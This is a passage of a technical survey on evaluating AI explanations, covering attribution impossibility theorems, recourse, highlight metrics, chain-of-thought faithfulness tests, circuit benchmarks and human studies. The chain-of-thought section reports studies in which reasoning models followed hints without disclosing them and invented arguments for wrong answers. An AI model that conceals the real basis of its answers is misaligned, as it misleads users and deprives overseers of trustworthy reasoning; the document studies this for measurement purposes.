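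A simple procedure therefore works for global explanations. It starts with all the features and removes them one at a time as long as v(S) stays at or above δ. The final set has no unnecessary features, although a smaller set may exist. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, the procedure is efficient for any model that computes its outputs quickly, including a neural network. If the features are also independent, another step-by-step procedure finds a global contrastive reason that is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

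For a single decision by a neural network or a collection of trees, even finding a set with no unnecessary features is NP-hard, which means that probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. This is a problem for a standard, because a refusal notice has to explain a single decision. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some models are small enough to check exhaustively. If a model has a dozen yes-or-no inputs, a computer can check all 4,096 possible combinations.

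### Scores that add up but don't give directions

Other theorems show that no explanation method can have certain combinations of properties. These theorems limit the formulas and pass marks that a standard could impose on everyone. They don't count against a shared vocabulary like the one Subhash and colleagues propose, because a theorem about two properties needs exact definitions of both.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency axiom with v(∅) set to the model's average output over some baseline. They call a method linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP meets both conditions, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline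 to the input.

Suppose a model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 0.5, while its average score is 0.4. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.1. But the score could either rise or fall with income near this applicant's level, because scores at other incomes can keep the average at 0.4. The attribution is 0.1 either way, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

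The theorem needs two assumptions. The possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as neural networks are, and the baseline must include some cases outside the applicant's neighbourhood. Then any rule for answering such questions from the attributions alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting its absence, each for the least favourable model. No rule based on these attributions can guarantee a better trade-off between the two than guessing by coin toss, which gives 0.5 for both.

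Real models might be easier to interpret than the worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well explanation methods could tell whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on local slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

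A defender of a common standard could give up completeness and use gradients instead. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the change in question is small enough. But gradient scores don't divide the output among the features, which someone asking what produced a 94% risk estimate may want. Another option is to query the model directly. For models whose output never changes faster than their input, about 20,000 queries can show whether changing ten features by up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity. That requires access to the model, which applicants rarely have. The theorem shows that one type of attribution cannot answer every question, but sensitivity and specificity could still be shared metrics for any method once someone has stated the question.

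### Advice that has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, start from what the applicant needs. They call an attribution *recourse sensitive* if it always points towards a good enough outcome within the person's reach:

φ(x) = α(y − x), with α > 0,

where y is an input that the person can reach and that gives the result they want. If no such input exists, the attribution can be anything. They call an attribution robust if it is continuous, meaning that it never jumps when x changes slightly.

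One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile photo only if the person stands out enough from the background. In a simplified version, x is the person's brightness minus the background's, the website accepts photos with |x| ≥ 1, and the user can change x by at most 1. At x = 0.01, the user can reach 1 with a change of 0.99, but reaching −1 would take a change of 1.01, which is too much, so the advice must be to increase x. At x = −0.01, it must be to decrease x for the same reason. At x = 0, either direction works, but recourse sensitivity rules out advice of zero, because doing nothing would leave the photo rejected. Since the advice is negative just below 0 and positive just above it, it could only be continuous if it were zero at 0, so it has to jump. If it recommends the smallest change that works, it goes from −0.99 at x = −0.01 to +0.99 at x = 0.01.

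The conflict would disappear if users could change x by at most 0.9. Nobody between −0.1 and 0.1 could then get a photo accepted, so the advice could pass smoothly through zero in that gap. For models with one feature, Fokkema and colleagues prove that, ignoring people who already have the result they want, continuous advice exists only if the people it sends up and the people it sends down form groups that don't touch. They also prove a more general result: under mild conditions, for any measure of benefit based on the outputs before and after a change, there is a continuous model for which recourse and robustness are incompatible.

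This is a problem for shared pass marks, because a strict limit on max-sensitivity would reject correct advice about the photo. Fokkema and colleagues would give priority to recourse, which seems right, since advice that varies smoothly but doesn't work is of little use. However, two nearly identical people can then receive opposite instructions. Offering both directions as a set would reduce this problem but make the explanation less compact. A developer could also use a model whose accepted cases form a convex region, such as x ≥ 1 alone, because the nearest accepted point is then unique and moves smoothly, but few useful models are that simple.

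A similar conflict arises when the applicant stays the same and the developer retrains the model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are so closely correlated that equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, no ranking can be both faithful and stable unless it allows ties. A faithful ranking would have to change with the model. They verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. In their credit example, SHAP can identify income as the main factor in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

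Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties, which means giving up a full ranking. A more serious drawback for a refused applicant is that the average describes what models trained in this way tend to do, rather than what the one model that refused the application did.

### The best explanation for each neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and plain gradients, all do the same kind of thing. Each fits a simple model g to the complicated model f around an input x₀:

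g* = the g that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)].

Here ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ measures the error. The methods differ only in their choice of ξ and ℓ.

Suppose the model is f(x) = x² and the input is 1. The tangent line, 2x − 1, is best for tiny changes. It is off by only 0.01 at x = 1.1, but at x = 3 it predicts 5 instead of 9. The line 4x − 3 is exact at 3 but off by 0.19 at 1.1, so neither line is better for every purpose.

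Han and colleagues prove a general version. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least

d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case error of any simple model in G over all inputs.

The theorem holds because no simple model has a worst-case error below d. Every explanation therefore has some input where its error is at least d, and any neighbourhood that includes this input satisfies the theorem. The theorem is trivial if f is simple enough to belong to G, because d is then zero.

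They also compared methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients were among the best when they tested explanations by setting features to zero, but gradients and smoothed gradients did best when they added small random noise instead. This fits Yeh and colleagues' finding that how the features are changed largely determines which method scores best.

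The theorem is the least troubling of these results for a common standard, because the standard only has to drop the requirement of accuracy in every neighbourhood. It could specify, say, income changes of up to 10%, and the best explanation for that neighbourhood would follow from the formula. But someone would have to choose and justify the neighbourhood for each use, and the resulting explanation could be badly wrong about an applicant whose income doubles.

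### What an explanation reveals about other cases

Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that it would have accepted them if they had earned £45,000. The applicant will probably assume that £46,000 would also be enough. Günther and colleagues ask when an explanation supports conclusions like this.

They start with all the models that the applicant considers possible. Seeing the decision eliminates those that would have decided differently, and seeing the explanation eliminates those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if this second step also narrows down what the model might do on a random sample of other inputs. If the model could be arbitrarily complex, many common explanations fail this test. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth.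 The proofs show that such a model can be changed in a few tiny regions to produce the required explanation without changing its outputs on the sampled inputs. The same is true for any finite number of explanations.

A loan applicant who is given a counterfactual, such as that an income of £45,000 would be accepted, can't be certain that £46,000 would be too. But if the lender guarantees that £45,000 is the nearest accepted income, the applicant learns that every smaller change in income would fail. Most software for finding counterfactuals searches for a nearby case and can't guarantee that it has found the nearest.

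An uninformative explanation can still be useful, and Günther and colleagues don't claim otherwise. For example, a developer looking for bugs can follow up a hint that later proves wrong. Their definition of informativeness counts only conclusions that are certain, so it ignores an explanation that makes some models much less likely without ruling any out. It also doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals. Every real decision tree has a limited depth, so SHAP counts as informative about it once the recipient knows the limit, even if the limit is so large that the explanation may reveal almost nothing.

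A standard could avoid the negative result by dropping the assumption that recipients know nothing about the model's complexity. It could require a notice to state how quickly the score can change, or to guarantee that the decision would be the same for every income above £45,000. The lender would then have to prove that guarantee, and might need a simpler model. Applying such a requirement to language models would also require new theory, because Günther and colleagues' results cover only tabular data.

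## Carrying the same measures to other models and kinds of explanation

Most of the formulas so far score a list of numbers or a short rationale, for a model with a few separate inputs such as income or a missed payment. Text has no such ready-made units, and people often explain language models with paragraphs of English or maps of internal components. For one framework to judge all of these, its properties must mean the same thing for every model and form of explanation.

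### Words, word pairs and spans

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* illustrates three kinds of highlight with the example of a model checking a claim against a passage about Los Angeles County. The claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The first kind of highlight marks single words, such as "Rodney" and "California". The second marks pairs of words, one from each text, such as "USA" and "California". The third marks pairs of longer spans, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". Unlike single words, pairs can show that the model connected two parts of the input.

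Researchers usually compare highlights by their top k items, but an item can be any length. In this case, the top two single words cover two words of text, the top two word pairs cover four, and the top two span pairs cover 16. The span pairs include a match between "Rodney King riots" in the claim and the same phrase in the evidence. If an evaluator deletes the top two items and checks whether the model changes its verdict, the span pairs have a large advantage simply because deleting them removes more text.

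Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, correct for this by giving every kind of highlight the same budget of words. For an input x, the budget is

θ(x, k) = the number of distinct words in the top k span pairs.

(Strictly, they count tokens, the words and word fragments a language model reads.) In the example, θ is 16, so the single-word method gets its top 16 words, and the word-pair method gets enough pairs to cover 16 words. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein then adapt four properties.

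For faithfulness, they delete or keep the chosen words, record whether the predicted class changes, and average over many values of k. For agreement with people, they work down each ranking and compare it with words that human annotators marked. Precision P is the share of the method's words that the annotators also marked, and recall R is the share of the annotators' words that the method has found so far. The score is

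AP = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) Pᵢ,

which is high when the annotators' words come near the top. An evaluator can also check whether word pairs and spans connect the same parts of the text as the annotators did, but single words connect nothing, so only the word-level score covers all three kinds.

To measure simulatability, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein train a second model to predict the first model's outputs, once with explanations and once without, and report the gain in accuracy. They use no human participants and rely on earlier evidence that such scores correlate with human judgements of how useful explanations are.

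They measure compactness with entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is an item's share of the total importance. Lower entropy means a simpler explanation. Two items with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, while two equal items have 0.69. The correction here equalises the number of items, not the number of words, so two equally important single words get the same score as two equally important span pairs containing 16 words in total. Entropy measures how concentrated the importance is, which is only loosely related to how long the explanation takes to read.

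The comparison covered two datasets, two models and three ways of computing importance, giving 12 cases. Single words had the best comprehensiveness in seven cases and word pairs in the other five. Spans had the best sufficiency in seven cases and helped the simulating model most in nine, raising its score by up to 7.9 points. Spans and word pairs also agreed with the annotators more than single words did. But on the fact-checking dataset, both often failed to beat randomly chosen words on sufficiency, so ranking first among the three did not always mean a good score.

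These results come from BERT and BART, which are small by current standards, and from tasks that compare two texts. The budget is also not fully neutral, because the span method sets it. If that method favoured long phrases, the other two would have to include words they scored as unimportant, and the ranking might change if single words set the budget instead. Even so, this is a good case for shared formulas, because the same properties still apply when the form of explanation changes, and the correction is explicit enough for someone else to vary.

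Inputs that mix text with pictures need more choices of this sort. Saifullah and colleagues, who tested explanations of document-reading models, had to decide what counted as one feature in each medium. They chose whole words for text and square patches for images. Because a group with more numbers in it can collect more importance, they add up the scores within each group and multiply the total by

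w = (size of the smallest group) / (size of this group).

A one-token word and a 16 × 16 patch of colour pixels each contain 768 numbers in this setting, so both keep their full scores. A word that the model reads as three tokens has its score divided by three. This stops long words from looking important merely because they are long, but the scaled scores generally no longer add up to the change in the model's output, even if the original scores satisfied completeness.

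### Written reasons and step-by-step reasoning

Language models can also explain their answers in prose. Some give reasons along with an answer, and reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, a series of steps that comes before the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that removal tests do not work on written reasons, because these tests delete parts of the input and the reasons are not in the input. Researchers have devised several other tests, all of which they describe as tests of faithfulness.

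| Test | What the evaluator does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | Adds a word to the input that changes the answer | The written reasons omit the word |
| Hint | Adds a hint that leads the model to a particular answer | The model follows the hint without mentioning it |
| Early answer or filler | Cuts the reasoning short or replaces it with dots | The answer stays the same |
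| Added mistake | Puts an error in one step and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the first part and lets the model continue | The answer changes |
| Matching attributions | Compares the input words that drive the answer with those that drive the reasoning | The two sets of scores differ |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget the content of each step in turn | The answer never changes |

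These tests can easily give conflicting results. Suppose a language model refuses a loan because of a missed payment and writes reasoning that correctly identifies this cause, but would have refused without writing anything. The reasoning is accurate, yet it fails the filler test because the answer did not depend on it. Removal metrics had the same problem with the credit model, where deleting a missed payment changed nothing as long as a court judgment remained. The added-mistake test also fails a model that corrects the error and so keeps its answer, even though the model was clearly using its reasoning.

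The inserted-word and hint tests check for influences that the explanation left out. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test of the factors the explanation included. The evaluator changes the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. This test is closer to what a refused applicant needs, since they will act on the reasons they were given.

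### Why one model was 39%, 75% and 95% faithful

Hint tests have produced the most quoted numbers. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Anthropic separately trained models in settings that rewarded following wrong hints. The models followed the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time, and they often made up arguments for the wrong answer.

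Anthropic acknowledged that hints are not a normal part of an exam and that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. An influence might be harder to hide when a model can solve the problem only by writing out the steps. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other language models.

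Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers decide whether a chain of thought mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to classify 10,276 cases in which 12 models had switched to a hinted answer. A search for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", classified 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which separately judged whether the hint was actually a reason for the answer, classified 69.7% as faithful.

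The gap was widest for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. The search and panel together classified 97.3% of these cases as faithful, compared with 53.9% for Sonnet. Only the search and panel classified the reasoning as faithful in 883 cases, and only Sonnet did in two. The rankings also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. DeepSeek R1, which Anthropic had found to be 39% faithful, scored 94.8% with the search and panel and 74.8% with Sonnet. *Lie to Me* (2026) suggests that the gap between 39% and 74.8% could come from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

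These results seem to show only that mentioning the hint is different from presenting it as a reason. Whether a text does either could have a fairly objective answer, so the results don't seem to support Young's broader conclusion that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. A standard could require judges to check whether the text presents the hint as a reason, and could publish their instructions. But this would not guarantee that a judge applied the instructions correctly, or make scores from different judges comparable.

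### Is an unmentioned influence a false explanation?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a more fundamental objection to hint tests. They argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced a language model. They ran the filler and unlearning tests on chains of thought that had failed a hint test, and many passed, more than half in some models.

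They also sampled up to 128 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would mention the hint. If n answers followed the hint and c of them mentioned it, the estimate is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and a hint from a professor, this came close to 0.9 with 16 answers. For hints hidden in the question's formatting, it stayed almost flat in the smaller models. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the models were leaving things out for lack of space.

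This is hard to accept because, under the formula, the chance of at least one mention can never fall as k grows. If a model mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its answers, 16 answers would include at least one mention 89% of the time. At 0.1%, the curve would look flat. Random mentions at different rates could therefore produce both patterns. Anthropic also found that chains leaving out the hint were longer, which counts against a simple shortage of space, though it tested different models. In practice, a refused applicant would get only one of the 16 explanations.

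Their other experiment is more informative. It separates the effect of a hint into a direct part and a part that passes through the reasoning:

direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning).

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, and the new reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose p starts at 0.2. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises p to 0.3, so the direct effect is 0.1. Leaving out the hint but inserting the new reasoning raises p to 0.5, so the indirect effect is 0.3. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all the small models they tested, even though the new reasoning never mentioned the professor.

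This is good evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer, but weaker evidence that the reasoning was accurate about the model. A made-up argument for answer C, of the kind that Anthropic observed, would also make C more likely, and anyone who read it would still not know about the professor. The tests in the table that edit or replace the reasoning measure only its influence on the answer, not its accuracy.

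The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions was also unreliable. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement can be high despite such errors when most cases contain no mention. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests on cases without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

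### Whether improvement on one test carries over

If all these tests measured one thing, a model trained to do better on one should do better on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them on one test and trained the model to prefer the best.

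Training on one of the tests that edit the reasoning improved results on another such test in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. We would expect about 36 if the tests were unrelated. But training on the added-mistake test made results on the paraphrase test worse in 8 of 12 comparisons. This makes sense, because the added-mistake test rewards a model for changing its answer when the reasoning changes, while the paraphrase test rewards it for keeping the same answer.

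Training on the unlearning test carried over more reliably, improving results on the editing tests and the matching-attributions test, taken together, in 24 of 30 comparisons on one dataset and 23 of 25 on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the test as a training target, though the average gains were small, at 0.013 to 0.020 on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also mentions a finding that making a model forget irrelevant or shuffled text can change unlearning scores substantially, so part of the score may reflect damage to the model. The test is also hard to apply to mathematics and code, because a model that forgets a number or an operator may lose it everywhere.

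Metrics with familiar names can also give misleading results. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adapts sufficiency, completeness and necessity to chains of thought. It defines sufficiency by how much uncertainty about the answer remains once the reasoning is known. The researchers compared two models and predicted their ranking from how often each mentioned its influences. One version of necessity reversed that ranking. The difference was statistically significant, so more data would probably not have corrected the error.

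Simulatability is easier to apply to prose explanations than faithfulness is, but Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein mention that written reasons can give away the answer. "We refused this application because of a missed payment" lets anyone predict the output perfectly without learning anything about the model. An evaluator therefore needs some way to discount explanations that state the answer. Highlights need less of this discounting because they only repeat parts of the input.

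### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

The remaining explanations describe what happens inside a model and are a large part of current research. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 31% of the explainability papers they examined were about concept-based explanations, a category that includes sparse autoencoders, and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations.

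At each step, a language model holds its intermediate results in a long list of numbers, h. A sparse autoencoder turns h into a much longer list of features, a, and then tries to rebuild h from them. A common way to train one is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|,

where ĥ is the rebuilt list. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Nothing in this formula requires the features to match concepts that the model uses, so researchers need a separate test for that.

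A *circuit* is a set of a model's components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. In one much-studied task, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A circuit for this task might contain a few dozen connections out of many thousands.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set out to provide lasting evaluation standards for such explanations. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and it fixes the tasks, models, altered inputs and metrics. To test a circuit C, the evaluator runs the model on the original sentence but replaces everything outside C with the values those components take on an altered sentence. The score is

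f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the altered one, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the whole network, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, then f is 6/8, or 0.75.

This is a form of sufficiency, since the evaluator keeps the selected part and replaces the rest, but it requires new choices. The evaluator must choose how to alter the sentence, which largely defines the task, because replacing "Mary" with a random name tests something different from swapping the two names. The evaluator must also decide how to measure a circuit's size when some methods select components and others select connections. Mueller and colleagues count a component as all of its outgoing connections, and they average over many circuit sizes so that they don't have to choose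 a single cut-off.

They also split faithfulness into two metrics because researchers had been using the word for different goals. Some want to find the components that help the model do the task, while others want every component that affects it, including harmful ones. Suppose a circuit leaves out some harmful components and beats the full model, with f = 1.2. This raises the first metric, which is the area under the curve of f across circuit sizes. The second metric is the area between that curve and 1, so it counts the same result as an error of 0.2. The benchmark gives each meaning its own name, and a shared vocabulary would need to do the same for other ambiguous terms.

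The best circuit-finding method on average was an adaptation of integrated gradients. On the second metric, where 0 is perfect, it scored 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B on the Mary and John task and 0.22 on hard science questions, compared with 0.74 for random circuits on both. Mueller and colleagues also used a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. Measuring the effect of each connection separately had produced the best circuits for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, but it did worse than chance at recovering the known circuit. They had used fewer examples for this slow method, but they also note that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when several connections change together. Removing single features caused the same problem in the credit model.

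### Matching a model to an algorithm

A circuit shows which components matter, but not what they compute. *Causal abstraction* is an attempt to define when an account of the computation is correct. The researcher writes down an algorithm, matches each of its variables to some part of the network, and checks whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. To work out 17 + 25, the usual school method adds 7 and 5, writes down 2 and carries 1. The researcher replaces this carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, so the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, replacing the features that supposedly store the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the network also outputs 32, this supports the match between the algorithm and the network. *Interchange intervention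 accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the two agree.

The definition is more demanding than most faithfulness metrics because it requires a claim about what a part of the model does, as Merry and colleagues wanted. It can also distinguish models that produce the same outputs by different routes, which no metric based on outputs alone can do. But a low score is ambiguous. Llama 3.1 8B gets 96% of the benchmark's additions right, yet the best method for locating the carry averaged only 54% across layers and reached 65% in the best one. The model may not use the school method, or it may store the carry somewhere the locating method does not cover.

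Sparse autoencoders did poorly on this test. On multiple-choice science questions, Mueller and colleagues looked for the variable that stores the position of the right answer in Gemma 2 2B. A method that uses the algorithm to guide how it learns features averaged 76%, compared with 63% for a selection of the model's raw neurons and 54% for a selection of sparse autoencoder features. They concluded that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons across the benchmark. The autoencoders were publicly available and not trained for these tasks, so the result does not rule out better ones, but it does show that a feature with a convincing label may not be a good guide to what the model computes.

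### Two algorithms for one network

Even a perfect score may not identify a unique algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites earlier work showing that researchers can align many algorithms with the same network. For example, suppose a network stores three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. Researchers can align it with an algorithm that computes s = x + y and then adds z, or with one that computes t = y + z and then adds x.

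With inputs (1, 2, 3) and values borrowed from (4, 5, 9), the first algorithm changes s from 3 to 9 and outputs 12. In the network, the researcher can match s to the shared level of x and y. Raising both by 3 gives (4, 5, 3), which also adds up to 12. The second algorithm changes t from 5 to 14 and outputs 15. In the network, raising y and z by 4.5 each gives (1, 6.5, 7.5), which also adds up to 15. The same holds for any other numbers, so both algorithms score 100%, even though the network computes neither s nor t as a separate step.

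Both accounts correctly predict what happens after a swap, so someone who wants to control the network could use either, and having two seems to do no harm. It does seem to be a problem for someone who wants to know which facts the model combined first. For that person, a standard should require researchers to report the rival algorithms they tried and how well those scored.

The more serious objection concerns the mapping between network and algorithm, which in the example used simple sums of the stored numbers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, *any* network matches *any* algorithm perfectly, under fairly weak conditions. One condition is that different inputs produce different internal values. A complex enough mapping can then identify the input from those values and compute the algorithm's result itself. The paper also reports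 over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

Allowing only linear mappings, such as weighted sums, avoids the theorem. But a model may store information in more complicated ways, which a linear mapping would miss. This is the dilemma of the title, and it already affects the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on MIB, reports that non-linear methods substantially improved the scores for locating variables. These methods may have found information that linear methods could not detect, or they may have done more of the computation themselves.

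To help tell these apart, researchers could run two controls, fitting the same kind of mapping to a randomised copy of the network and to a deliberately wrong algorithm. If either control scores nearly as well as the real match, the mapping is too powerful for the score to mean much. The benchmark's private test set offers partial protection. For the Mary and John task, it contains names that are absent from the public data, so a mapping that had memorised its examples rather than learned the algorithm would fail there.

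### Which formulas transfer

The table sorts the main properties by whether the formula transfers unchanged, needs a new parameter that someone has to choose, or is replaced by a different measurement with the same name. The robustness entries follow from max-sensitivity, which requires a distance between two explanations. There is an obvious way to define that distance for two lists of scores for the same words, but not for two paragraphs or two circuits.

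| Property | Words, word pairs and spans | Written reasons and reasoning steps | Circuits | Variables matched to an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | New parameter: how many words to remove | Only the word survives: tests of mention, use and forgetting | New parameters: the altered input and how to count size | Only the word survives: agreement after swapping internal values |
| Robustness | Transfers for single words; new parameter for others: how to compare different pairs or spans | New parameter: the distance between two texts | New parameter: the overlap between two circuits | New parameter: the overlap between two sets of features |
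| Compactness | Transfers for an equal number of items, whatever their length | Only the word survives: length, since there are no importance scores | New parameter: how many connections a component is worth | New parameter: whether to count features or steps of the algorithm |
| Agreement with people | New parameter: whether to match words or connections | Only the word survives: readers' ratings | Only the word survives: people rarely expect a particular circuit | Only the word survives: a person chose the algorithm beforehand |
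| Simulatability | Transfers for an equal number of words | New parameter: how to discount reasons that state the answer | Only the word survives: a list of connections does not tell a reader the output | New parameter: which swaps to predict |

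## Testing with people whether a good score means a useful explanation

Someone choosing an explanation method usually wants the one that helps people most. A computed metric can guide that choice only if explanations with better scores are more useful. Researchers have tested this for some metrics, mostly with disappointing results, but the tests are hard to compare because they use different measures of success.

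### Four things a study can measure

Suppose a lender wants to know whether its refusal notices work. It could ask applicants whether they are satisfied with them, which measures *liking*. It could ask them to rate qualities such as clarity or accuracy, which measures *perceived quality*. It could show them other applications and ask what the model would decide, which measures *simulatability*. Or it could track how well applicants do when they reapply, which measures *performance* on the real task.

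Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) draw similar distinctions in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They hypothesise that good and satisfying explanations give users a good understanding of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If each step reliably led to the next, the lender could rely on a short satisfaction questionnaire and would not need to measure understanding, trust or performance.

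Hoffman and colleagues also developed such a questionnaire. They tested it by having eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong, so even a significant difference would not have shown that the questionnaire can detect an explanation that sounds fine but doesn't help.

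### Running a simulatability experiment

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out a careful design for measuring simulatability. In their *forward* test, participants predict what the model will do with new inputs:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, which gives a baseline.
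3. They return to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again, and the change in accuracy is the effect of the explanations.

In the *counterfactual* test, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

Participants see no explanations of the inputs they are tested on, because some explanations give away the answer, such as LIME's, which came with a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal also balanced the test so that the model was right on half the inputs and wrong on the other half. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores it and gives the true answer will predict its output 90% of the time on an unbalanced test, but only 50% of the time on a balanced one.

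Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods with 32 students, using movie reviews and a table of personal records from which a model predicted income. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, from an average baseline of about 71%. A method that compares each input with a typical case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. None of the other results was statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one significant result even if no method worked, so these two are fairly weak evidence. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual tests.

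Other early studies found much the same. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study in which heat maps did not help people predict how a system would answer questions about pictures. It also describes a study with a more positive result, but people in that study predicted the output from the explanation alone, so the explanation could have helped them by revealing the answer.

### Do faithfulness scores predict simulatability?

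Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) and compared the results with a faithfulness metric. They pointed out that Hase and Bansal's participants always took the baseline test first, so practice could have improved their later scores. Colin and colleagues therefore put different people in each condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of 723 who passed their checks.

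The experiment had three scenarios. In one, a model told huskies from wolves using the background, and participants had to discover this bias. In another, a model distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. They did this three times, with fresh images each time. While studying the images, most groups also saw heat maps from one of six attribution methods. One group saw no heat maps, and another saw maps that highlighted eye-catching areas without using the model. The last group matters because any added picture might make people pay more attention.

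Colin and colleagues define usefulness after K training examples as

Utility-K = P(ψ_K(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ₀(x) = f(x)),

where f(x) is the model's output, ψ_K is the prediction of a participant who trained with explanations, and ψ₀ is the prediction of one who trained without them. They then combine the three rounds into one score. With Grad-CAM heat maps, participants predicted the husky model correctly 78%, 86% and 84% of the time, compared with 56%, 66% and 63% without heat maps, for a combined score of 1.34.

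| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
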